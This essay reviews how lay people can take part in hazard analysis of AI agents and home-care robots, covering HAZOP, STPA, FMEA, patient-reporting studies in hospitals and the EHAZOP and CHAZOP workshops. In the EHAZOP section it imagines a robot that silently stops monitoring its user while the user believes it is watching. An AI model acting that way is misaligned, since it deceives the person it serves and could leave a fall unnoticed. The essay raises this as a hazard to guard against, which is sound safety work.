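# Asking lay people what could go wrong with AI agents: methods, evidence and use

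## Hazard analysis and the case for involving lay people

Hazard analysis means working out how a system could do harm before anyone uses it. In chemical plants, aerospace and medicine, small teams of specialists normally do this using structured methods. An AI agent is an AI system, in software or in a robot, that takes actions towards a goal with some independence from its user. Agents act in kitchens, inboxes and hospital wards that their developers have mostly never seen. The people who live or work there may know of hazards that the specialists don't, which is a reason to involve them in the analysis.

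A robot in the flat of an older man who lives alone might offer to video-call his daughter whenever it classifies him as lonely. An engineer reviewing the design would probably ask whether the camera misreads a tired face as a sad one, and what happens when the network drops. The man might think of problems that can arise even when every part works. The robot could make its offer while a friend is visiting, and the friend would learn that he is lonely. He might say yes every time because refusing feels rude. The calls might interrupt his daughter at work, and she might begin to count them as visits. A home-care worker might add that the camera can come on while she is helping him wash. Few studies bear directly on whether lay people do name such problems, or whether developers would have missed them.

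### Hazards, conflicts and the people who might name them

Harm is damage, such as an injury, a humiliation or a leaked secret. A hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A hazard can occur without causing harm. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material on a day when the wind carries it away from everyone. In the flat, a camera running at bath time is a hazard even if the daughter happens not to answer.

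An unwanted behaviour is something an agent does, or fails to do, that the people affected object to, whether or not it breaks the specification (the written statement of how the agent must and must not behave). The offer in front of the friend, for example, may follow the robot's specification exactly and still be unwanted. A value conflict occurs when satisfying one thing people care about means giving up another. It can arise within one person, as when the man wants both company and privacy, or between people, as when his daughter wants to know how he is and he would rather she didn't.

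"Stakeholders" is the usual word for everyone with an interest in a system, and it lumps together four groups who know quite different things:

- Direct users give the agent its tasks or live with its help. The man is one.
- Some people feel the effects without using the agent at all, like the daughter at work or the friend on the sofa.
- Intermediaries speak for those affected. An ombudsman for care-home residents has heard hundreds of complaints, but at second hand.
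- Professionals from other fields, such as nurses or social workers, know the work the agent enters and may know nothing about AI.

A lay participant is a person without professional expertise in AI, safety engineering or the system under study. Most users and bystanders fit this definition. A nurse can fit it too, but nurses have years of training in care, so a workshop of nurses is weak evidence about what hazards patients would find.

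### Three methods

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, examines a detailed design piece by piece. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), issued for hazardous industry in the Australian state, set out the usual procedure. The main input is a drawing of the plant's pipes and instruments. The designer explains what one pipe is for, and the leader then takes the team through guide words such as MORE or LATE, which turn an intended function into a "what if?" question. For MORE FLOW, the team asks what could cause too much flow, what would follow, whether the operator would notice and whether existing safeguards are enough. If they aren't, the team records the problem and names a person to deal with it, rather than stopping to solve it. The output is a record of deviations, causes, consequences, safeguards and actions. HAZOP is also used well beyond pipes.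 The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), includes examples from a broad range of applications, and researchers have adapted the guide words to ethical hazards. For the robot, MORE might mean ten offers a day, and LATE might mean an offer after the man has gone to bed.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from the observation that parts can each work as intended and still cause harm together. Leveson and Thomas give an example in which no component failed. A car-rental firm in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

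STPA has four steps:

1. Define the purpose. Stakeholders name what they value, and the analyst turns each value into a loss to prevent. The analyst then lists the system states that could lead to those losses (the hazards) and inverts each one into a constraint.
2. Draw the control structure, a map of who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. These are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
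4. Write scenarios that explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe command might go unexecuted.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. In the video call example, the robot could fail to offer a call on a bad evening, offer one while the friend is in the room, connect before the man is dressed, or leave the camera running after he has said goodbye. The analysis produces requirements and test cases, each of which the analyst can trace back to a loss. A team can begin with just one controller, one command and one thing being controlled, so the analysis can start long before the design is finished. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison, but they advocate the method and cite workshop presentations as evidence.

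Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, begins with a list of components or a flowchart of a process. The team asks how each part or step could fail and what the effect would be. In the version common in hospitals it then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity (*S*), likelihood of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*), and multiplies the scores into a risk priority number:

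RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

The number runs from 1 to 1,000, and the output is a ranked list with corrective actions for the top entries. In *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy*, a hospital team planning a new radiotherapy procedure treated anything under 125 as low risk and anything over 250 as a risk it had to reduce. Because the ratings are multiplied, very different failures can get the same score. If the robot often mistakes tiredness for sadness (3 × 7 × 6) and rarely connects the call to a stranger (9 × 2 × 7), both failures score 126. According to the NSW Department of Planning, FMEA is good at finding single failures that matter but poor at finding combinations of them. A team could also easily leave out an offer made at an embarrassing moment, because it isn't a component failure.

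### Who normally takes part

The model HAZOP team for a new chemical plant consists of an experienced independent chairperson, four engineers (design, process, electrical and instrument) and the manager who will run the site. The New South Wales guidelines also warn that their outline will not enable a group without HAZOP experience to carry out a study. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* explains that teams are used because experts with different backgrounds find more problems together than they would separately. This is an argument for variety, but only among experts. The radiotherapy team's eleven members (five medical physicists, three radiation therapists and three radiation oncologists) settled the severity scores among themselves, without input from patients on how bad a given failure would be.

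The law sometimes requires employers to involve people exposed to a hazard in analyzing it. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* lists HAZOP and FMEA among the acceptable methods. The analysis team must have expertise in engineering and operations and include at least one employee with experience of the specific process. Employers must also consult employees and their representatives on the analysis and give them access to the results. This is a precedent for participation, but a limited one for lay participation, because workers who run a process every day are experts in it and the participation clause does not cover nearby residents.

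Practice in AI companies looks looser and narrower. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who develop complex systems, advise on them or teach the subject. Some said that engineers were the main people doing hazard analysis, and one recalled that colleagues usually left a designer out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title." Regulated industries accounted for most use of formal methods, and some organisations had reasons not to look for hazards, because a company is easier to blame for a hazard it has written down. Eight interviews, arranged through personal contacts and referrals, cannot show how common these practices are, and AI development has changed considerably since. People's reluctance to talk is also informative. The researchers had approached 37 people,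 and two of those who agreed asked to see the questions first.

Lack of time and the need for approval from the person in charge limit participation further. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in paediatric and adolescent hospital care that produced 19 proposed topics and 8 completed analyses. Seven of the others fell through because participants lacked time, and three because the person in charge thought an analysis unnecessary. In every case, the person responsible for the unit or process decided whether to go ahead.

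The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, has the fullest recent list of practices for identifying and analysing risks from general-purpose AI. It gives seven examples of ways to identify risks: bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), expert consultation, fishbone diagrams (for tracing root causes), forecasting, risk taxonomies, scenario planning and threat modelling (for mapping how a threat could happen). It lists STPA separately, as a way to analyse risks.

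The inventory lists users and affected communities alongside domain experts under "expert consultation", so lay participation has no entry of its own. Bengio and colleagues cite developers who use bug bounties and threat modelling, whereas for consultation they cite emerging guidelines. They also report that many people consider risk analysis more likely to find risks when it includes affected communities, but this opinion does not establish how large the effect is.

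### The argument for and against

The first argument for involving lay people is that they know the setting. The University of York's *Identifying hazards*, guidance on robots in healthcare, notes that an analyst's view is limited and that everyday work differs from official procedure. For example, staff are officially never supposed to act on a spoken medication order, but a robot that enforced the rule could delay a patient's medicine or push staff into working around it. Clinicians are the people who know this, so the example supports consulting insiders more than lay people. The same reasoning applies where the insiders are lay people. The man's flat has no written official procedure, and he is the one who knows when his friends come round.

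Lay people also bear the consequences, so they have a reason to look for problems that a company may have a reason to overlook. Their values are also at stake, and the first step of STPA depends on those values because Leveson and Thomas define a loss by what stakeholders find unacceptable. An engineer can guess that the man minds being pitied in front of a friend, but the man can say so himself. But the handbook also allows management, regulators or customers to set the losses, so a team can follow the method correctly without meeting anyone who lives with the system.

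The argument against involving lay people is that they do not know how the system works. Someone with no idea how the robot estimates loneliness will not ask what happens when a software update shifts the threshold. Even if they took a course in machine learning, they still could not see much of what an agent does. The man can object to an offer he hears, but not to one that never came on the evening he needed it, or to a stored record of his moods that he has never seen. The problem is worse with software agents, since a user may read a single summary at the end of dozens of steps.

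Specialists have a version of the same problem. Martelaro and colleagues report that team members who analyse machine-learning systems may not understand the inner workings of the algorithms, and struggle to break a system into parts to find the source of a fault. This makes their advantage over lay people smaller, but they can still read the logs and run the system many times.

The two arguments mostly concern different hazards, and the boundary between them is fairly clear from STPA's steps. People need no technical knowledge to say what would count as a loss, but they need a lot to explain why a controller would issue a bad command. Lay participants could plausibly add most at the step between these two, identifying the contexts that make an ordinary action unsafe, because they know about visitors, bath times and family quarrels. For this reason, some researchers have included affected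 people in STPA.

A harder objection is that one good nurse or social worker might be able to describe the same contexts for hundreds of households. If so, developers need professionals from other fields rather than lay participants. A study that compares lay people only with engineers cannot settle this question.

### Four questions for any study

Whether a hazard that lay people identify counts as new depends on the comparison list, the list of known hazards that researchers check it against. This may be a published standard, an expert taxonomy or the developers' own notes. A hazard that is new to the developers can already be in a published standard.

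Lay participants can imagine failures that the system could never produce, or that are too unlikely to be worth spending money on. Lists made by experts need the same scrutiny. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked two hospital teams' analyses against direct observation, other professionals' views and the hospital's incident reports. Such checks are among several ways to assess a hazard list.

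Coverage is the share of a system's hazards that a group has found. Finding ten genuine hazards is a poor result if the system has a hundred. Nobody has a complete list of hazards for an agent that can act in any home, so researchers can only estimate coverage.

Some of the concerns lay people raise are easier to act on than others. A developer can do little with "It's creepy." "It offers a call while someone else is in the room" is much more useful, because the developer can turn it into a constraint that forbids this, as in STPA, and test whether the robot keeps to it. But constraints don't resolve value conflicts. If the daughter wants a call whenever her father seems low and he doesn't want her to know, either constraint overrides one of them, and someone has to decide whose wish the robot will follow.

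## How hazard lists are judged, and what hospitals learned from patients

To call a hazard new, a researcher has to decide that nothing on the comparison list covers it, and two researchers can easily disagree. Suppose the home robot's developers listed "may disclose personal information to third parties", and the man says "it offers to ring my daughter while my friend is here". One researcher would count the man's item as covered, while the other would count it as new because nobody reading the developers' wording would think of testing the robot with a visitor in the room.

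*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two lists of risks from a clinic for patients on blood thinners. Two of the researchers independently decided which risks appeared on both lists. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.48. They then added a category for partial matches, such as "Unaware of patient transport needs" and a broader failure to notice special requirements, and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. The longer list covered 28% of the shorter one when only full matches counted, and 46% when partial matches counted too. A count of new hazards therefore means little unless the study also gives its matching rule.

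Much of the difficulty in judging hazard lists comes from differences in the level of detail. In *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT*, Habli, White and colleagues held hazard identification workshops in England's health service with 19 clinicians, 12 engineers, two researchers and one patient representative, and reviewed safety reports for 20 IT systems. Some hazards, such as "network unavailability", were technical faults not linked to any patient harm. Others, such as "wrong prescription", were so general that they could apply to any clinic. A group can also lengthen its list by splitting one general hazard into ten specific ones, so the number of items is a poor measure of a list's quality.

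Another measure is the share of items that reviewers accept as real hazards. This guards against lists full of impossible failures, but it depends on who the reviewers are. In workshops that Habli and colleagues ran, engineers called many events hazards, such as a delay in care, but clinicians treated them as ordinary quality problems from which staff would recover. Engineers would therefore score a list of delays much higher than clinicians would.

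Researchers can also check which predicted hazards turn into incidents. When Shebl and colleagues searched three years of a hospital trust's incident reports on two antibiotics, they found 22 relevant incidents, of which 13 were of types that their two FMEA teams had predicted. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, which neither team had listed. A consultant who read the teams' work identified other things they had left out, such as checking for allergies.

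Incident reports are better for finding gaps in a list than for striking items off it. A real hazard may be too rare to cause an incident in three years, or staff may see the incident and not report it. *Patient safety in primary care* cites research by Classen and colleagues in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of adverse events (injuries caused by medical care rather than by the illness). In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom still recommend regularly comparing FMEA results with local incident reports to catch what the team left out. Developers of a new agent can't make this comparison until people are using it.

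### Estimating the hazards nobody found

The overlap between two groups' hazard lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards both groups missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If 40% of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about 40% of all the fish.

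As an invented example, suppose the robot's developers list 30 hazards and a lay group lists 24, with 12 hazards on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards. The lay group found 12 of the developers' 30, which is 40%. If it also found 40% of all the hazards that exist, its 24 hazards are 40% of the total:

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

On this estimate, 60 − 42 = 18 hazards remain unseen.

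The calculation is only right if the groups search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. But some hazards are obvious to everyone. Suppose that 88 hazards exist, 16 of them obvious and 72 obscure. Each group finds 12 of the obvious ones, with 9 in common. Of the obscure ones, the developers find 18 and the lay group 12, with 3 in common. The totals are still 30, 24 and 12, so the estimate is still 60, but 46 hazards remain unseen instead of the 18 that the estimate implies. The obvious hazards increase the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

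The formula instead overestimates the total when each group finds mainly its own kind of hazard. Suppose there are 66 hazards, 36 technical and 30 domestic. The developers find 27 technical and 3 domestic hazards, and the lay group finds 4 technical and 20 domestic. The groups have only 5 hazards in common, so the formula gives 30 × 24 / 5 = 144, more than twice the true number. If they had no hazards in common, the formula would divide by zero.

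Matching errors also change the estimate. In the original example, a strict researcher who accepted only 6 of the 12 matches would double the estimate to 120. Combining lay people and developers is most useful when they know different things, which is also when the estimate is least reliable. It can still be a useful sign that a list is far from complete.

### How far expert teams agree

The cleanest way to find out how much hazard lists vary is to give two similar teams the same method and the same subject. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes how the two antibiotic teams did this. Each team had seven health professionals, including a senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. In four 90-minute meetings, each team analysed how the hospitals gave patients intravenous vancomycin and gentamicin.

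Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total at 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which the two teams together had found 83.

The teams' priorities differed even more than their lists. They gave different risk priority numbers to all 17 failures that both had listed, and the second team's numbers for these failures added up to nearly four times the first team's. One team scored running out of the drug at 16, and the other scored it at 210. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. Shebl suggests that the teams' membership explains some of the differences in how they mapped the process. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews.

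Potts and colleagues compared two methods, using groups with memberships as similar as they could make them. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, and both worked from the same map of the clinic's tasks with the same facilitators. One group spent six hours on a health-care version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a structured brainstorm of "what if?" questions and listed 61, only 17 of which had a full match on the longer list. None of the 12 most serious risks that the FMEA group wanted to pursue, which included recording the wrong dose, had a full match on the shorter list. The people, the methods and the time all differed, so the study can't separate their effects. None of the ten participants had used such methods before, and a practised team might do better.

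Potts and colleagues also used capture-recapture, counting each partial match as half a match, to estimate that there were about 190 risks in total, of which the two groups had found roughly 110. The true number is probably higher, because both groups used the same map and so had the same gaps. Earlier safety work at the clinic had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood. The FMEA group did raise patients' understanding of their treatment, but set the topic aside because it didn't fit the procedure, keeping only an item about explaining a new dose.

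*Evaluating inputs of failure modes and effects analysis* reports a similar effect among staff of an adult ADHD service. A diagram of the system helped them cover it thoroughly, but following the diagram made it harder for them to imagine new risks. Lay participants who start from a developer's diagram of an agent may well have the same difficulty, since the diagram is unlikely to include other people who are present, such as a friend on the sofa.

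Variation of this size has many ordinary causes. The University of York guidance lists the analyst's experience, the time available, the scope of the study and who is consulted. Comparison lists also tend to come from a single method of analysis, as in 49 of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*.

When a lay group names hazards that a team of engineers missed, a second team of professionals might have named just as many. In Shebl's study, the second professional team listed 50 hazards, 33 of which the first team had missed. A different list is therefore not enough to show lay insight, and the same caution applies to claims that school pupils have named new hazards.

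A study needs at least two expert groups and one lay group, preferably several of each, to show that lay people contribute something distinctive. The researchers could then check whether lay and expert hazard lists overlap less than expert lists do with one another. They could also check whether lay groups keep finding a kind of hazard that no expert group finds. The second check is probably more informative, because differences in vocabulary can also lower the overlap.

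A developer who only wants a longer list needs less proof, since almost any second team will add to it. In *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, teams from hospitals in Singapore and London analysed the move to home dialysis independently, then adjusted the results together. But this supports adding a second team of any sort, and another team of engineers may be easier to arrange than a lay one.

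### What patients notice

Hospitals offer better evidence on lay reporting than most settings, because researchers can compare what patients say with medical records. In Massachusetts, physicians used parallel methods to review interviews with 998 people who had been in hospital in 2003 and the same people's medical records. They found at least one adverse event in the interviews of 23% of patients and in the records of 11%. They found 11 serious and preventable events in the records and 21 in the interviews that the records did not contain, nine of which happened after the patient had gone home. Agreement between interviews and records on whether a patient had suffered any adverse event was poor (kappa 0.20). The interviews took place 6 to 12 months after the hospital stay, so patients had probably forgotten some events.

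Physicians tend to accept patients' reports of harm. *Patient safety in primary care* describes a survey by Zhu and colleagues in which 29% of 2,582 patients reported "negative effects" of hospital care, and physicians classed 71% of these cases as adverse events. According to AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US health research agency, patients could identify events that other methods may have missed.

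A broader question produced a much lower rate. For *What can patients tell us about the quality and safety* (O’Hara, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018), researchers visited 2,471 patients at their bedsides on 33 wards in three English hospital trusts and asked whether anything about their care had concerned them. If so, they asked what had happened, why it seemed a safety concern and what might prevent it. In all, 579 patients gave 1,155 reports, which a panel of patient volunteers sorted into categories they devised. Two clinical researchers then screened every report against the national definition of a patient safety incident, which is an unintended or unexpected event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Doctors made the final decision on any report that either researcher had passed.

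The doctors accepted 406 reports, or 35%. About one patient in ten had reported at least one accepted incident. The rate varied enormously by subject, as these six of the categories show:

| Patients' category | Reports | Accepted as safety incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 114 | 83% |
| Health and safety | 27 | 67% |
| Staffing | 153 | 42% |
| Compassion, dignity, privacy and respect | 135 | 25% |
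| Communication | 251 | 22% |
| Environment (noise, light, cleanliness) | 141 | 6% |

Many of the reports were never likely to meet the definition, because the opening question deliberately left out the word "safety", which patients often understand narrowly. The 65% that did not meet it is therefore not a measure of how often patients were wrong. The reviewers relied on the patients' accounts alone and did not consult records. At the first stage they agreed on 62% of classifications. O'Hara and colleagues call this good, but it leaves a lot of room for judgement. For example, faeces that stayed on a toilet-roll holder until the next day counted as an incident, but full bedpans that staff had left in the toilets for hours did not.

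In one rejected report, a partially sighted man was afraid of what would happen in a fire. The side bars of his bed were up, he didn't think he could get out, and nobody had explained the procedure to him. The reviewers presumably rejected the report because there had been no fire, but it would be one of the more useful contributions to an analysis of what could go wrong on the ward.

Reviewers rated 99% of the accepted incidents as negligible, minor or moderate, but judged at least 90% avoidable. O'Hara and colleagues argue that small failures can give early warning of larger ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it in this study. The sample also left out people who were too ill or distressed to take part, could not give informed consent, or spoke neither English nor Urdu. A study of home robots with the same exclusions would leave out many of the people who depend on them most.

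### Patients inside the analysis

Patients' incident reports describe past events, whereas people doing an FMEA predict what could go wrong. The closest thing to a direct comparison of patients' and professionals' predictions is *Patient Involvement in Evaluation of Safety in Oral Antineoplastic Treatment* (2019), from a Danish cancer clinic that gives patients tablets to take at home. Patients and health professionals carried out separate FMEAs of the same treatment. Both groups rated poor information about the treatment as a high risk, and the professionals gave the same rating to failures in checking for drug interactions. The professionals concentrated on hospital procedures, while the patients identified risks both in the hospital and at home. Both groups found the work meaningful but the risk priority numbers difficult.

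There was only one patient analysis and one professional analysis, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between teams. But the patients' extra risks lay in the place that the professionals don't see, just as some of the extra events in Massachusetts had happened after discharge. Chance would not obviously produce that pattern, so it is better evidence of lay knowledge than a count of unmatched items would be.

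Other hospitals have put patients or relatives on the same team as staff. Van Tilburg describes a team that studied chemotherapy on a children's cancer ward and included a patient's parent. In *Safer Type 1 Diabetes Care at Home*, parents and clinic staff together analysed two processes, changing an insulin dose and looking after a sick child. The researchers taught the method with real examples and written materials at the reading level of an eight- or nine-year-old, and participants drafted maps of the process before each two-hour meeting. This suggests that lay people can take part in FMEA despite its technical form. But we can't tell from a joint list which hazards the staff would have missed without the parents.

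These projects also differ in who judged severity. In the diabetes study, participants rated how often a failure would occur and how likely someone was to detect it, but only clinicians rated how bad it would be. AHRQ PSNet's *A systematic proactive risk assessment of hazards in surgical wards* (2012) describes patients being directly involved in determining severity. Clinicians know better what a high glucose reading does to a child's body, but they know less than patients about what it is like to wait in pain. Involving the people affected in judging severity looks more suitable for the robot in the flat, where many of the possible losses are of privacy or dignity.

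### What carries over to AI agents

Patients add a good deal of information about what happens where staff are absent. This is the hospital finding that transfers most easily to AI agents, and it supports the expectation that lay participants will mostly add hazards from their own homes and routines.

Evidence from people's reports of past events applies less well to their predictions. The patients in Massachusetts and England had all been in hospital, and even the Danish patients, who were making predictions, knew the treatment. Someone who has never used an agent has no such experience. Professionals can find hypothetical hazards difficult too. Habli and colleagues observed that engineers were more comfortable with them than clinicians, who put more weight on problems they had actually met. We therefore can't use the hospitals' acceptance rates to judge how realistic lay people's guesses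 about a new agent would be. The nearest equivalent to a patient is probably someone who has used a similar agent for months. Even with such users, the way researchers ask matters. O'Hara and colleagues note that patients may be reluctant to volunteer safety problems but will describe them when prompted. Naming a failure unaided may also be harder than recognising one.

Hospitals also have an agreed definition of an incident and a profession with the authority to apply it. A doctor can reasonably decide whether a missed dose could have caused harm, but no engineer has the same standing to decide whether a robot's offer humiliated a man in front of his friend. If researchers copied the hospital procedure with developers in the doctors' place, they would probably lose many of the complaints about dignity and communication. It would be better for engineers to judge whether the agent could behave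 as described in each item, and for the people affected to judge whether they would mind.

Reports from an agent's current users could be checked against its logs instead of medical records, though the logs would have similar gaps. A log might confirm that the robot offered a call at seven o'clock, but unless the robot had detected the friend, only the man could report that someone else was in the room.

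## Workshops that apply safety-engineering methods

The hospitals that included patients or parents in an FMEA mostly taught them the existing method. Other researchers have adapted the methods so that people without engineering training can use HAZOP or contribute to STPA. In these workshops, a small group meets for a few hours with a facilitator, a short description of a system and a set of prompts. The published workshops are few and small, and several had no lay participants.

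### EHAZOP

EHAZOP (ethical HAZOP) is a version of HAZOP for robots that help people at home, many of whom are frail or have dementia. Menon, Rainer and colleagues proposed it in *EHAZOP* (2024) because they thought users, relatives and the public should be able to raise ethical concerns without first learning technical vocabulary. Rainer's website, Stories and Computing, defines an ethical hazard as any event, property or characteristic of a system that could lead to ethical harm. Its examples include addiction to the robot and loss of privacy.

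EHAZOP participants look for deviations from what the user expects rather than from what the designer intended. A robot can therefore deviate even when it works as designed. This suits lay participants, who have expectations even though they have never seen the specification. But it also makes the results depend on how well participants can guess what the real user would expect.

Most of the guide words come from HAZOP but have new definitions. The questions in the right-hand column are invented and are about the robot that offers to call the older man's daughter.

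| Guide word | Deviation from the user's expectation | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | The robot does more of something | What if it watches his face all day? |
| LESS | The robot does less of something | What if it only ever offers to call one person? |
| EARLY | Something happens sooner | What if it offers a call before he has noticed feeling low? |
| LATE | Something happens later | What if the offer comes the morning after a bad evening? |
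| OPPOSITE | The effect is the reverse | What if the call leaves him lonelier? |
| DIFFERENT | Something differs in another way | What if it calls his sister instead? |
| IN ADDITION | Something extra happens | What if it also tells his daughter why it is calling? |
| NEVER | Something he expects doesn't happen | What if it offers no call on his worst days? |

A session has four steps:

1. The facilitator shows participants the robot, explains what it does and answers questions.
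2. Participants receive the guide words and a short introduction to using them.
3. The group picks a function and a guide word and asks a "what if?" question. It can bring in the robot's physical design, or its autonomy (how much it does without asking).
4. The group imagines situations that fit the question, discusses whether anyone could come to ethical harm, and records the hazards.

The workshops used three functions. The robot reminds the user to take medication at a set time. If it infers from the user's activity and expression that they are lonely, it offers a video call with a relative. If the user hasn't moved for a long time, it suggests stretching exercises, then watches and gives feedback.

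The record gives a name and a sentence of explanation for each hazard but, unlike that of an ordinary HAZOP, no causes, safeguards or person responsible for dealing with it. The guide words have changed between versions. The 2024 list had seven, a later paper added DIFFERENT, and Stories and Computing has ten, including TOO MUCH and NOT ENOUGH. Nobody has tested whether people find more hazards with one list than with another. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, so the adaptation depends on the expertise of whoever does it.

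Stories and Computing also recommends EHAZOP for AI without a body. A group considering an email agent could ask what would happen if it replied EARLIER than its user expected, before the user had read the draft. But both published workshops used humanoid robots.

### The video call under MORE and OPPOSITE

In the 2024 workshop, Menon and colleagues took MORE to cover anything about the video call that exceeded or overrode what the user expected. They found seven hazards this way. Most participants thought that the group could have found the first four without EHAZOP:

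- *Lack of privacy.* The user objects to any monitoring of their face.
- *Lack of informed consent.* The user never understood that the robot was monitoring them, or has forgotten.
- *Loss of human autonomy.* The robot always arranges the calls, so the user loses the skill or the motivation to arrange one.
- *Loss of human control.* Repeated offers break the user's concentration.

The other three took longer to emerge, and participants thought they would probably have missed them without the method:

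- *Robot addiction.* The user takes the offers as signs of friendship and starts to prefer the robot to people, who may not seem so concerned.
- *Dehumanisation.* The robot keeps reacting to the user's expressions as if something were wrong, and the user begins to see their own face as a problem.
- *Erosion of confidence.* The robot wrongly decides how the user feels, and the user believes it over their own judgement.

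The group then combined MORE with autonomy. They imagined a robot that had learned when its user did not want to be watched, and stopped watching at those times without telling them. The user would believe the robot was monitoring them when it wasn't, which the group classed as deception. This could be dangerous for someone who relied on the robot to notice a fall.

OPPOSITE led to three more hazards. If the robot did the reverse of what its user expected, the user could lose trust in all its functions. An invitation to socialise could conflict with a custom of temporary seclusion, which the group recorded as a lack of respect for cultural diversity. The third hazard was "lack of associative control". If the robot only suggests company when the user feels bad, the user may start to associate company with feeling bad. For example, the man in the flat might come to think of talking to his daughter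 as something he does when he is sad.

This last hazard has little to do with the definition of OPPOSITE, since it can arise when the robot does just what the man expects. Most of the MORE hazards can also arise without the robot doing more than expected. The guide words seem to have worked mainly as conversation starters, and participants said they valued the freedom to interpret them. Menon and colleagues recommend letting a group move between guide words as ideas occur, instead of finishing one before starting the next.

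That freedom makes the discussion livelier but removes much of what makes HAZOP systematic. Seven guide words and three functions make 21 pairs, but the 2024 results include hazards for only four. The group ran out of time before it reached the medication reminder. It therefore recorded nothing under LATE or NEVER for that function, although a late or missing reminder is probably the most obvious way such a robot could injure someone.

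Many of the entries also describe what happens to a person rather than what the robot does. One example is "The user doubts their own feelings". To write a rule that prevents this harm, a developer would first have to work out which behaviour causes it, perhaps the robot repeating its offer after the man has said he is fine.

### CHAZOP

Lay participants need a description of the robot that they can follow, and CHAZOP (creative HAZOP) is a way to produce one. Menon, Rainer and colleagues describe the method in *X-HAZOP*. Someone first drafts a text about the robot, which can be a factual description, a user story or fiction. A group then applies guide words to its plot, setting, characters, theme, structure and point of view, and revises the text. X-HAZOP is their name for the family of methods that includes CHAZOP and EHAZOP.

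The CHAZOP guide words concern how information reaches the reader. Suppose a developer's draft reads, "The system infers affective state from multimodal sensing and initiates a contact prompt." The group applies NEVER to the setting and notices that the reader never learns where the camera is. It also applies LATE to the characters and notices that the daughter appears only when her phone rings, so nobody has thought about what she might be doing. A revised draft might begin, "A camera in the living room watches the man's face while his daughter is at work."

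The evidence for CHAZOP comes from two workshops at an arts centre in Belfast, where ten or eleven fiction writers (the published counts differ) applied it to their own stories. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, report that each story was about 5,000 words long and took about an hour. The writers liked the method, and their average agreement that it helped them write understandable texts was 87.5%, based on only four people's answers.

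None of the texts described a robot, and no lay reader compared a text before and after revision. The pupils and researchers who tried EHAZOP worked from one-sentence descriptions of the functions. Menon and colleagues plan a workshop that combines the two methods, but there is no evidence yet that CHAZOP helps lay people find hazards.

A clearer description could also narrow what people think of, as the diagram did for the ADHD service's staff. If the man is always alone in the story, readers may not think of a visiting friend, but including the friend means the writer has already found the hazard for them. Giving each group several stories with different people present would make readers less likely to overlook visitors, but the writer would still be finding those hazards for them.

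### The researchers' workshop and the school workshop

The participants in the 2024 workshop were the paper's five authors. Three met in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a test home, and two joined online. They had expertise in architecture, narrative analysis, ethics and assistive robotics. They considered two functions and the physical design of ARI, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, and recorded 21 hazards, counting a hazard again when it appeared in a different form. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that using themselves as participants may have introduced biases. The workshop shows that the people who designed the method can use it, but provides no evidence about lay people.

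The second workshop, reported in 2025, did have lay participants. Thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 from a girls' school in Hatfield, north of London, took part in a half-day session with Pepper, a smaller humanoid robot, which they had already seen in videos. The school offered a class due to attend an event on computer ethics. The pupils met the robot, asked questions and worked in groups of five to seven. Like the researchers, they ran out of time and covered only some of the guide words and functions.

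Menon and colleagues published the hazards from both workshops in one table of 16 entries. Besides those from the video call, the table lists users starting to treat the robot as an authority, feeling intimidated by it, and trusting it with a wider range of medical matters than it can handle. The exercise coach could also leave people unable to tell for themselves when they need to move.

Both groups noticed that the robot might not respect cultures that value silence, stillness or meditation. Menon and colleagues say the pupils noticed this sooner, though they give no times, and attribute the difference partly to the two groups' backgrounds. This is possible, and would be a useful example of lay knowledge, but there were also more pupils than researchers. The organisers also already knew about the hazard by the time of the pupils' session, so they may have been quicker to recognise it.

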